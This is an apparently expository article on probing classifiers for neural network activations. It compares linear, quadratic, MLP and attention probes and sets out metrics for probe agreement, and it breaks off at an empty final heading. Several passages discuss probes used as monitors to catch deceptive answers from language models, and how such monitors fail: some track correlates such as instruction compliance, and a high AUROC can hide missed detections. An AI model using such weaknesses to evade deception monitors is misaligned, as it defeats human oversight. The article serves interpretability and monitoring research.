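# Why different kinds of probe disagree about what a neural network encodes

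## What a probe is and which kinds are in use

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network, whose weights stay fixed. The property might be a word's part of speech, the topic of a paragraph or the truth of a statement. When a probe predicts the property well on new inputs, researchers commonly say that the network "encodes" it. But this conclusion can depend on the kind of probe. A probe that is itself a small neural network may succeed where one that computes a weighted sum of the activations fails, and two weighted-sum probes fitted by different rules may give different answers about the same input.

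Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates what were perhaps the first probing studies to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of several image-recognition networks and called these classifiers probes. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once, a comparison that holds only as long as the probe doesn't change the network.

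### The procedure, on true and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated statements from the template "The city of X is in Y". For each city they wrote one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could have scored well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true.

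A language model breaks such a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations, and many papers call them the model's representation. The simplest probes need one vector per statement, so researchers have to pick a layer and a token. In models of this kind, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at "city" cannot reflect a country named later in the sentence. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Meta's open language model, Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 and the full stop that ends the sentence. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" were close together whether or not they were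 true.

The researcher freezes the network, runs every statement through it and stores the chosen vector with its label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The network never receives the label. Marks and Tegmark then subtract the average vector from each one, fit the probe on a random 80% of the statements and score it on the remaining 20%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows nearly the same procedure on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a 70/30 split. Only the score on the held-out statements counts, because when the vectors have more components than there are training statements, even a weighted sum can usually fit the training labels perfectly, whatever those labels are.

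Belinkov's formal description of probing shows that a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe, so a score of 95% never measures the network alone.

### Linear probes: one family, several fitting rules

A linear probe computes a weighted sum. For an activation vector $h$, its score is

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b,$$

where $w$, the probe direction, holds one weight for each component of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. A positive score counts as "true". The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability. Geometrically, the points with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and $w$ points straight across it. All linear probes draw on this one set of functions. What differs is the rule that picks $w$.

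The difference-of-means probe uses the least machinery. Its direction is

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

the average activations of the true statements minus the average activations of the false ones. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this direction:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together among statements with the same truth value.

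Marks and Tegmark explain the correction with a hypothetical case that a two-component vector can illustrate. Suppose truth contributes $t = +1$ or $-1$ to the first component, while an unrelated feature adds an amount $f$ to both, so that $h = (t+f,\ f)$. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, which points along the truth feature, but its score is $2(t+f)$, so variation in $f$ makes the score a less reliable measure of $t$. The direction $(1, -1)$ gives $(t+f) - f = t$, which doesn't depend on $f$, and LDA lands very close to this direction once a little independent noise makes $\Sigma$ invertible. LDA is therefore the better classifier here, but its direction is about 45 degrees from the one in which the network stores truth, which difference of means finds exactly.

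Logistic regression picks $w$ and $b$ by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the training statements,

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(s(h_i)) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s(h_i))) \,\big],$$

which punishes confident mistakes most heavily. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, a convenience that Alain and Bengio point out. If a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, though, the loss has no finite minimum. Lengthening $w$ always lowers it a little more, and gradient descent gradually turns $w$ towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A linear support vector machine seeks a wide gap directly. With labels $\tilde y_i = \pm 1$, it minimises

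$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - \tilde y_i\, s(h_i)\big),$$

where $C$ sets the price of letting a statement fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Statements well clear of the boundary on the correct side contribute nothing to the sum.

Some of these rules agree under ideal conditions. Marks and Tegmark prove that, given infinite data, logistic regression and LDA give the same direction if the two classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Difference of means also gives that direction if the clouds are round as well. Real activations come in finite samples and may not take either form. Researchers often treat the rule as a setting to choose. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) lists logistic regression, difference of means and LDA as candidates for a truth probe, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares logistic regression, a support vector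 machine, difference of means and an MLP.

The cosine similarity probe and the low-rank linear probe are close variants of the linear probe. The cosine similarity probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes the cosine between $h$ and the mean of the positive class, minus the cosine between $h$ and the mean of the negative class. This equals a linear score divided by the length of $h$. A linear probe for $k$ classes has a weight matrix $W$ with $k$ rows. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) limits the rank of $W$ by writing $W = LR$, where $R$ reduces $h$ to $\ell$ numbers and $L$ computes the class scores from them. This limit matters only when a property has many values, because the rank of $W$ can never exceed the number of outputs. A limit of ten restricts a probe for 45 parts of speech, but has no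 effect on a probe for true against false, which has a single row of weights.

### Quadratic, MLP and attention probes

Some properties belong to a pair of words. To predict which word in a sentence is the grammatical parent of another, Hewitt and Liang use a bilinear probe, which scores two activation vectors together as $h_i^\top A\, h_j$. If the same vector goes in on both sides, the result is a quadratic probe:

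$$s(h) = b + w^\top h + h^\top A\, h.$$

The last term puts a weight on every product of two components, so the score can depend on how components combine, while a weighted sum treats each one separately. Setting $A = 0$ gives the linear probe. Papers sometimes use a pure quadratic form, without the term $w^\top h$, as a baseline, but this form does not include linear probes as a special case.

The matrix $A$ has millions of entries, because their number is the square of the vector's length. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) use fewer parameters by replacing the last term with $\sum_r \lambda_r (u_r^\top h)^2$, a weighted sum of a few squared projections, and they extend the series to cubes and higher powers. They fit the linear part first, freeze it, and then fit each higher power in turn, so cutting the polynomial off at degree one leaves exactly the original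 linear probe.

An MLP probe inserts one or more hidden layers. With one, its score is

$$s(h) = W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $g$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This family also contains every linear probe: any number $x$ equals $g(x) - g(-x)$, so two hidden units are enough to reproduce a weighted sum. With enough hidden units an MLP can approximate any continuous function of the activations over a bounded region, quadratic ones included. The price is that its training loss is no longer convex. Two runs on the same data from different random starting weights can end in different probes.

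If training finds the best fit, a larger family of probes will fit the training data at least as well as any smaller family it contains. It may still do worse on held-out statements, because the extra flexibility can lead it to fit accidental patterns in the training set.

Attention probes take in many tokens instead of one. The older ways of reducing a text to a single vector are to keep the last token or to average over all of them. An attention probe learns the weights of the average:

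$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j\, v^\top h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q^\top h_i)}.$$

The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ scores the tokens as a linear probe would. If $q$ is zero, all tokens count equally and the probe is a linear probe on the average of the token vectors. Published code from the research group EleutherAI starts training with $q$ at zero. In this version, each token's weight also depends on its position, and as the position term goes to infinity, the probe becomes the last-token probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) pass each token's vector through an MLP before the attention step and sum over several pairs of $q$ and $v$.

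Attention probes can be more complex than linear probes in two ways. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a probe's capacity, its number of parameters, from its input span, the set of layers and tokens it reads. The paper's largest probe, a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers, is large in both respects. Comparing such a probe with a linear probe on the last token changes both the family of functions and the activations available, so a disagreement between the two could come from either change.

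### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a probe classifies correctly. It depends on a threshold, usually a score of zero. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^+ = s^-).$$

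Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 3, 2 and 0.5, and two false ones the scores 1 and −1. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true statement scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. If every score above zero counts as true, the accuracy is four out of five. Adding 10 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but lowers the accuracy to three out of five, because every statement then counts as true.

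An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reversing the labels turns any value into one minus itself, so a probe that scores 0.1 separates the statements well but ranks them backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cautions that a score of 1.000 means only that the probe ranked those particular test examples perfectly. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, so a monitor that is allowed very few false alarms can have a high AUROC and still miss most of what it should catch. *AgentDecept* (2026) documents this problem for linear probes on AI agents.

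### Three claims behind the word "encodes"

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that knowing the activations $h$ reduces uncertainty about the property $y$, so their mutual information $I(h; y)$ is greater than zero. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, places this at the lowest of its levels and notes that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement or anxiety. Activations meet the standard easily. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, so whatever a deep layer carries about the sentence was already in the text. Hewitt and Liang observe that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the cities example, such a probe could identify the two names and learn the geography from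 its own training data.

A stronger claim is that a simple function can read the property. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal printout of the image file. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would let a person recognise the lion in time to escape. Whether a property is readable depends on the family of functions allowed, and in most papers "readable" means readable by a linear function.

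The strongest claim is that the network uses the property in producing its output. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), an internal state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, and using it enables the system's robust behaviour with respect to the feature. A probe cannot establish that the network uses the information. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test for use, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

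A linear probe that does well on held-out statements is good evidence that the information is present and easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information. The network's later layers are nonlinear, so they could also use information that no weighted sum can extract. A low score is less informative than a high one, because the information may be missing, the probe may be too limited, or the training set may be too small.

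### Why the choice of probe is in dispute

Much of the disagreement over probes arises because people use the same experiment to support different claims. Early papers mostly used linear probes, but by 2019 MLP probes were at least as popular. Supporters of simple probes argued that researchers want to find information the network has made easily accessible, and that a complex probe may learn to compute the property itself. Others preferred complex probes because a network might store useful properties in nonlinear form. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues went further, arguing that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Their argument holds for testing whether information is present, but not for finding out what the network has made easily accessible. Hewitt and Liang tried to make the choice of probe more rigorous with control tasks,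 which have random labels that a probe can only memorise.

For some years this debate was mainly about grammar in word vectors, but probes now have more practical uses. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) uses logistic-regression probes to flag deceptive answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Hollinsworth and colleagues train probes to catch statements that a model believes to be false, including when it acts as an agent. Research by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the probes that guard Gemini against requests for help with cyberattacks.

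A monitor of this kind may only need the information to be present, so its builders have some reason to prefer the probe that scores highest. But the monitor must also respond to deception itself, in situations its training data did not cover. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight published linear probes for truth and deception. They found that many track something that was only correlated with truth in the training data, such as whether an answer complies with instructions.

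## How to measure agreement between two probes

Researchers who claim that two probes agree need to specify whether they are comparing overall scores, rankings of layers or models, verdicts on single examples, or directions. Two probes with the same accuracy can still give opposite verdicts on one statement in five, and two linear probes with very different directions can give nearly the same verdicts. The comparison also needs a baseline, because even two probes of the same kind will not match exactly if they are fitted on different samples from one source. A gap between two kinds of probe means little unless it is larger than the gap between two probes of the same kind.

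### How far a probe agrees with itself

Researchers usually compare the directions of two linear probes by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The lengths of the vectors play no part. In a space of 4,096 components, the cosine of two random directions nearly always lies within 0.05 of zero.

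In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test how reproducible a sentiment direction is. For each of three languages, they had 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They used ten topics to choose a layer and split the other fifteen at random into two groups. They computed a difference-of-means direction from each group, took the cosine of the two directions, and averaged the cosines over 100 such splits. They kept all the pairs on a topic in the same group, because sharing topics would have made the groups more alike than independent samples.

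Across four language models, this split-half agreement at the final token ranged from 0.737 to 0.870 in English, from 0.589 to 0.762 in Hausa and from 0.101 to 0.399 in Yoruba. Logistic-regression probes at the same layers still predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. For one model in Yoruba, agreement was 0.101 and accuracy was 62.5%. Each half held only about 30 pairs, so some of the instability comes from a shortage of data. Still, a cosine of 0.3 between two kinds of probe is hard to interpret without knowing the split-half agreement of each kind.

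Split-half agreement is a slightly pessimistic baseline, since each half contains only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from the theory of mental tests, corrects for this. If two halves agree at $r$, two samples of the full size should agree at about

$$g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

Said and colleagues calculate the cosine expected between directions from two sources, A and X, if only noise separates them, as $\sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_X)}$, where $r$ is each source's split-half agreement. For one Gemma 4 model in Yoruba, the split-half agreement was 0.399 for messages by native writers and 0.153 for human translations from English. These values give an expected cosine of 0.389, and the observed cosine was 0.327. Noise alone would produce a cosine nearly as low as the observed one, so 0.327 is little evidence that the two directions differ.

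The formula assumes that the two directions have independent errors, so it fails when they come from the same sentences. In all fifteen comparisons, native texts translated into English and back gave a direction closer to the original one than the formula predicts. Probes of different kinds usually share their training data, so their errors are also related, and their cosine can exceed the formula's prediction.

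The baseline also depends on the kind of probe. Said and colleagues repeated the test with logistic regression and found lower split-half agreement than for difference of means in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that they could compare. In English, one model's figures were 0.877 for difference of means and 0.676 for logistic regression. They had chosen the layers to suit difference of means, which somewhat favors that method. But *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a similar difference. Each probe had five versions, each trained without a different fifth of the questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another for probe weights, compared with 0.99 for differences of class means. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions,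 so versions trained on separate samples would probably agree less.

Low agreement can also mean that training stopped too early. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), ten fits of a direction for people's preferences that differed only in random seed had an average cosine of 0.82 after 1,500 training steps and 0.9999 after 10,000. High agreement doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended property. Without a check on sentence length, Said and colleagues would have selected a layer where the Yoruba sentiment direction agreed with itself at 0.943, but where its absolute cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997.

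A probe can give different verdicts on the same prompt even without being refitted, because activations vary slightly with the hardware and software. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the numerical format and on how many inputs the network processes at once (the batch size). Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three language models, using logistic regression and MLPs with one or three hidden layers, and compared their verdicts between runs that differed only in such settings. At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.76% changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different text. The rate was 0.15% when the two runs had produced the same tokens and 12.9% when the text differed. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

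Numerical noise does not explain disagreement between two probes that read the same stored activations. Such noise matters when a researcher compares results from separate runs on text that the model generates.

### Overall scores

The simplest way to compare two probes is to subtract one's accuracy or AUROC from the other's. Both probes should be tested on the same examples. The confidence interval should be for the difference, because two probes tend to fail on the same hard examples and separate intervals for each score ignore this.

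Suppose that on 1,000 test statements probe A is right 900 times and probe B 880 times. Both are right on 870 statements and both wrong on 90. Only A is right on 30, and only B on 10. The 960 statements on which they are right or wrong together cancel out of the difference, which is $(30-10)/1000$, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{30+10-\frac{(30-10)^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0063,$$

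so the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points. If someone treated the two accuracies as coming from separate test sets, the interval would run from −0.7 to 4.7 and the difference would look like possible noise.

Comparing two probes' AUROCs requires a different method, usually the bootstrap. The researcher draws test examples at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs on the same draw, records the difference, and repeats this about a thousand times. The spread of the differences gives a confidence interval. When the examples come in groups, whole groups have to be drawn together, which is why Said and colleagues resampled topics rather than messages. The interval leaves out the variation that retraining would add, because the trained probes stay fixed.

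Linear and MLP probes often score almost the same, and which one scores higher can depend on the dataset. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares the two at detecting misconceptions, using macro-F1, the average across classes of a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. On a dataset of 565 examples, the MLP probe scored lower than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024. On a dataset of 15,384, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. Overfitting on the small dataset could plausibly explain the reversal, though the datasets also differ in content. Judged by the size of the gaps, the probes nearly tie on both datasets, but a count of wins alone would make the two results look opposed.

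### The order of layers and models

Many probing studies care less about the score than about an order: which layer carries a property most clearly, or which of several models has the best activations for a task. Two probes can differ by ten points everywhere and still support the same conclusion. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. It replaces each score by its rank and correlates the ranks. With $n$ items, no ties, and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of item $i$,

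$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) built *GENEB*, a benchmark that ranks 40 models of DNA sequences by what linear probes can read from them. To check whether the ranking depended on the probes being linear, they scored 11 models on 13 tasks with both logistic regression and an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of 143 scores was 0.964.

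Part of that figure comes from differences between tasks. The benchmark's models average only about 0.1 at finding one kind of DNA methylation in *E. coli*, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best model reaches 0.90 at telling coding from non-coding DNA. Any two competent probes will reproduce that contrast, even if they rank the models differently. Averaging each model's scores over the tasks removes the contrast and gives a correlation of 0.973. With 11 models, just three swaps between neighbours in the ranking give $\sum d_i^2 = 6$ and $\rho = 1 - 36/1320 = 0.973$. The published averages contain about that many swaps. For instance, the models in second and third place trade positions, and the MLP probe moves the bottom model, HyenaDNA, just above its neighbour.

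Agreement varies much more within single tasks, where the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.98, with a median of 0.855. Ledneva and colleagues attribute the negative value to a task on which all the models scored about the same, so their order was mostly noise. Another task had a correlation of only 0.39. Researchers usually rank models on one task, so they can expect agreement closer to the median than to the pooled figure.

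*GENEB* also contains a baseline for rankings. Ledneva and colleagues kept the linear probe but varied its regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small, over five settings spanning a factor of 10,000. On the full training data, the rankings of the 11 models under different settings had an average correlation of 0.766 and a minimum of 0.436. Changing the penalty reordered the models more, on average, than replacing the linear probe with an MLP. Few people would use the extreme settings, so 0.766 probably exaggerates how much rankings vary in ordinary use. Even so, a ranking correlation of 0.8 between two probe families would be weak evidence that the family matters.

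When two probes are compared across layers, their accuracy at every layer is more informative than a single number. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes raised accuracy overall but did not change the shape of the accuracy curve. In one vision-language model, accuracy rose through layer 20 and then declined under both kinds of probe. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that the shape did change in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An MLP probe with two hidden layers scored up to 0.214 higher than a linear probe on spatial relations in the early layers, but the gain vanished by layer 10, so the MLP made the early layers look better relative to the late ones. The paper's main conclusion still held, because neither probe at any layer did as well as a linear probe on a plain list of the words in the caption.

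### Verdicts on single examples

If two probes have accuracies $a$ and $b$ on a two-class task, the share of examples on which they predict the same class can be anything from $|a+b-1|$ to $1-|a-b|$. Two probes that are each 90% accurate agree on every example if they misclassify the same 10%, and on 80% of examples if their errors never overlap. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of examples and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

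Raw agreement of 82% sounds high, but two probes that guess at random already agree on half of a balanced set. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each probe predicted classes at random, at its usual rate for each class. With balanced predictions $p_e = 0.5$, so 82% agreement gives $\kappa = 0.32/0.5 = 0.64$. As agreement rises from 80% to 100%, kappa rises from 0.6 to 1.

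The correction matters most for rare classes. Two monitors that each flag a random tenth of all inputs agree on 82% of them (81% that neither flags and 1% that both do), but $p_e$ is also 0.82, so kappa is 0. Between accurate probes, a kappa of 0.64 can arise just because both are mostly right. Two 90% accurate probes with independent errors also agree on 82% of inputs, which gives that kappa when the two classes are equally common. To find out whether such probes share mistakes, one has to compare their observed agreement with 82%, or measure how often one is wrong where the other is.

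Khatri's comparison of runs shows that an overall score can miss many changes in individual verdicts. At the twentieth generated token, accuracy differed between runs by an average of 0.31 percentage points, but 2.76% of verdicts changed, about nine times the accuracy difference. The changes nearly cancelled out, with 6,671 verdicts going from negative to positive and 6,813 from positive to negative. Kappa was 0.941, and AUROC changed by 0.05 points. Most of the changed verdicts were for examples close to the decision threshold, which can cross it without much effect on the ranking.

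Two probes may rank all examples identically and still give different verdicts, because their thresholds differ. Spearman's correlation, applied to the probes' scores on single examples, ignores thresholds. It weights the whole ranking equally, though, and many users care only about one end. Someone who reviews the 20% of conversations that a deception probe scores highest wants to know whether another probe would have selected the same ones. The Jaccard index measures this. For the top sets $A$ and $B$, it is the number of examples in both divided by the number in either:

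$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index is easy to misread as the fraction of members that two sets share. For sets of equal size that share a fraction $f$ of their members, $J = f/(2-f)$, so an index of 0.25 means that they share 40% of their members. Two random selections of 20% from the same population would share about a fifth of their members, for an index of about 0.11.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) use all these measures in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*. They trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from requests for information, using two datasets: RQ, with 4,997 questions from Twitter, and SRAQ, with 971 from Reddit. They took the last token's activations in two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and reduced them to the 64 directions along which the data varied most. On each dataset they fitted three probes: logistic regression, a linear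 probe with hinge loss (the loss used in support vector machines), and difference of means.

Logistic regression and the hinge-loss probe gave nearly the same results. The cosine between them was close to 1 at every layer, their rankings were almost perfectly correlated, and the top and bottom of those rankings overlapped heavily. Each example had only 64 numbers, which limited how much the two probes could differ. They may agree less on full activations with few training examples.

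Difference of means agreed less with the two trained probes. On RQ, its cosine with them was mostly below 0.7 and its rank correlation between 0.6 and 0.8, but its AUROC was also lower, so some disagreement is unsurprising. On SRAQ, its AUROC was close to theirs, but in the middle and late layers the cosine was about 0.5 and the rank correlation about 0.6. The top 20% of examples overlapped with a Jaccard index of only about 0.25, and the bottom 20% with about 0.5. The probes would look interchangeable from their AUROCs alone, but they would pick out mostly different questions for review.

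Yao and colleagues take the gap in overlap between the top and bottom of the rankings as a sign that rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. Class sizes alone would produce some of this gap on SRAQ, where about 63% of the questions are rhetorical. If two probes separated the classes perfectly but ordered the questions within each class at random, the overlap index would be 0.19 for their top 20% and 0.37 for their bottom 20%, because the bottom would be drawn from the smaller class. But class sizes cannot be the whole explanation, because Yao and colleagues report the same pattern on RQ, where rhetorical questions are a slight minority.

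The paper also compared probes of the same kind trained on different datasets. When a probe trained on one dataset was applied to another, its AUROC fell to between 0.7 and 0.8. The overlap between its top 20% and that of the local probe, trained on the second dataset, was often below 0.2, and the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was roughly 0.2 to 0.4. On the Reddit data, the local direction gave higher scores to long arguments built around rhetorical questions, while the direction from Twitter gave higher scores to short outbursts and throwaway jokes. These figures measure the effect of changing the training data, not whether two probe families or two fitting rules agree on the same data.

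### Probe directions and the data they act on

It is hard to say what counts as a high cosine. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 concepts on ResNet50, an image classifier. They then trained a second probe for each concept on the first probe's false positives. For horses, the positive examples were images without a horse that the first probe had wrongly labelled as horses. Although their training images never included the concept, the second probes classified it with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the first probes. The mean cosine between the first and second probes for a concept was 0.62. The cosine between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often occur together, was 0.44. So a cosine of 0.6, though far higher than random directions would typically give, can arise between a probe for a concept and a probe for its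 usual surroundings.

A low cosine can understate how much two probes agree. In a second test, *Reward Basis Decomposition* split 941 users into two halves and fitted a preference direction to each. The cosine between the directions was 0.372, but their scores on held-out data had a correlation of 0.92 and their accuracies were within 0.002 of each other. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average cosine of 0.25 among ten toxicity probes trained on different sets of 500 examples, and infers that their decision boundaries differ substantially. The boundaries may differ that much, but the low cosine doesn't establish it.

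The trouble is that the ordinary, or Euclidean, cosine treats every component of the activations alike, including those that barely vary. A weight on a component that is almost constant has hardly any effect on the scores, so the training data does little to determine it, and it can differ widely from one fit to the next. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the activations had 8,192 components, but the data effectively varied along fewer than 100 directions. The remedy is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

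$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}.$$

The numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The cosine is therefore the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same data.

A case with two components shows how far the measures can diverge. Let the components be uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 0.01, and take the directions $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. The Euclidean cosine is $(1-9)/10 = -0.8$, which suggests nearly opposite probes. The Mahalanobis cosine is

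$$\frac{1 - 9\times 0.01}{1 + 9\times 0.01} = \frac{0.91}{1.09} \approx 0.83.$$

The second component has a standard deviation of 0.1, so with a weight of 3 it changes the score by about 0.3, while the first changes it by about 1. The probes give similar scores because they share the first component, which varies more.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used the Mahalanobis cosine to explain why a truth probe trained on one kind of statement works on some other kinds and fails on the rest. For each pair of datasets, the researchers computed the cosine between a probe trained on the first and a reference probe trained on the second, using the second dataset's covariance. A linear fit of the transferred probes' AUROC against these cosines explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the Euclidean cosine.

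In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the test with other models, layers and properties. They used half of the target dataset to fit the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure AUROC. In every condition, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer far better:

| Model and property | $R^2$, Mahalanobis | $R^2$, Euclidean |
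|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |

They also derived the relationship. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means in the target data and $\Sigma_w$ the within-class covariance. A probe's signal-to-noise ratio is

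$$s = \frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_w w}},$$

the distance between the two classes' average scores in units of the typical spread within a class. If the scores in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, then $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the reference, take the LDA probe $\Sigma_w^{-1}\delta$, which has the highest possible ratio, $z$. With balanced classes, the total covariance is $\Sigma = \Sigma_w + \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. Substituting both into the Mahalanobis cosine gives

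$$\cos_\Sigma = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}},$$

which approaches $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ when $z$ is large.

As $s$ grows, the AUROC and the cosine both rise steeply at first and then level off, at similar rates. Plotting the AUROC against the cosine therefore gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of $1/\sqrt\pi \approx 0.56$ at the centre. At $s=1$ the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, while the line gives an AUROC of 0.75. At $s=2$ the cosine is 0.71 and the AUROC is 0.92, while the line gives 0.90. The curve flattens near the top, so the law is an approximation even when all its assumptions hold.

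The relationship breaks down in four situations that Ying and colleagues tested. With difference-of-means probes as the reference, $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.79, because their directions can be far from the LDA direction that the proof requires. With the within-class covariance in place of the total one, the cosine becomes $s/z$, which doesn't level off, and $R^2$ was 0.83. In synthetic data where even the best probe separated the classes poorly, each task had a line with its own slope, and a single line for all of them had an $R^2$ of 0.666. In synthetic data with unbalanced classes, where the rarer class made up as little as 0.4% of the data, $R^2$ was 0.84. Such imbalance is normal for a monitor that looks for rare misbehaviour. The relationship also depends on a good estimate of the covariance. Keeping only the variances of single components reduced $R^2$ on the general language tasks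 from 0.936 to 0.002.

The law has limited use for forecasting, because fitting the reference probe requires labelled data from the target task, and anyone with that data can measure the AUROC directly. It is more useful for explaining why so many Euclidean cosines failed to predict transfer.

When two probes are compared on the same task, the Mahalanobis cosine under the total covariance can be well above 0 only because both probes are usually right. Suppose two probes are each 90% accurate on balanced classes with Gaussian scores, and their scores are unrelated within each class. An accuracy of 90% puts the class averages $s = 2.56$ standard deviations apart, so $s^2/4 = 1.64$ and the cosine is $1.64/2.64 = 0.62$. Kappa is 0.64 for the same reason. The within-class covariance gives a cosine of 0 for this pair, so it is better for finding out whether two accurate probes rely on the same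 features, although it is worse for predicting AUROC.

The Mahalanobis cosine also depends on the dataset used to compute the covariance. If the second component in the worked case had a variance of 1 in another dataset, the cosine between the two probes would change from 0.83 to −0.8. The Euclidean cosine remains relevant when someone adds a probe direction to the activations to see whether the network's output changes, because the whole vector then has to be right, including the components that barely affect the probe's scores.

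### What carries over to MLP probes

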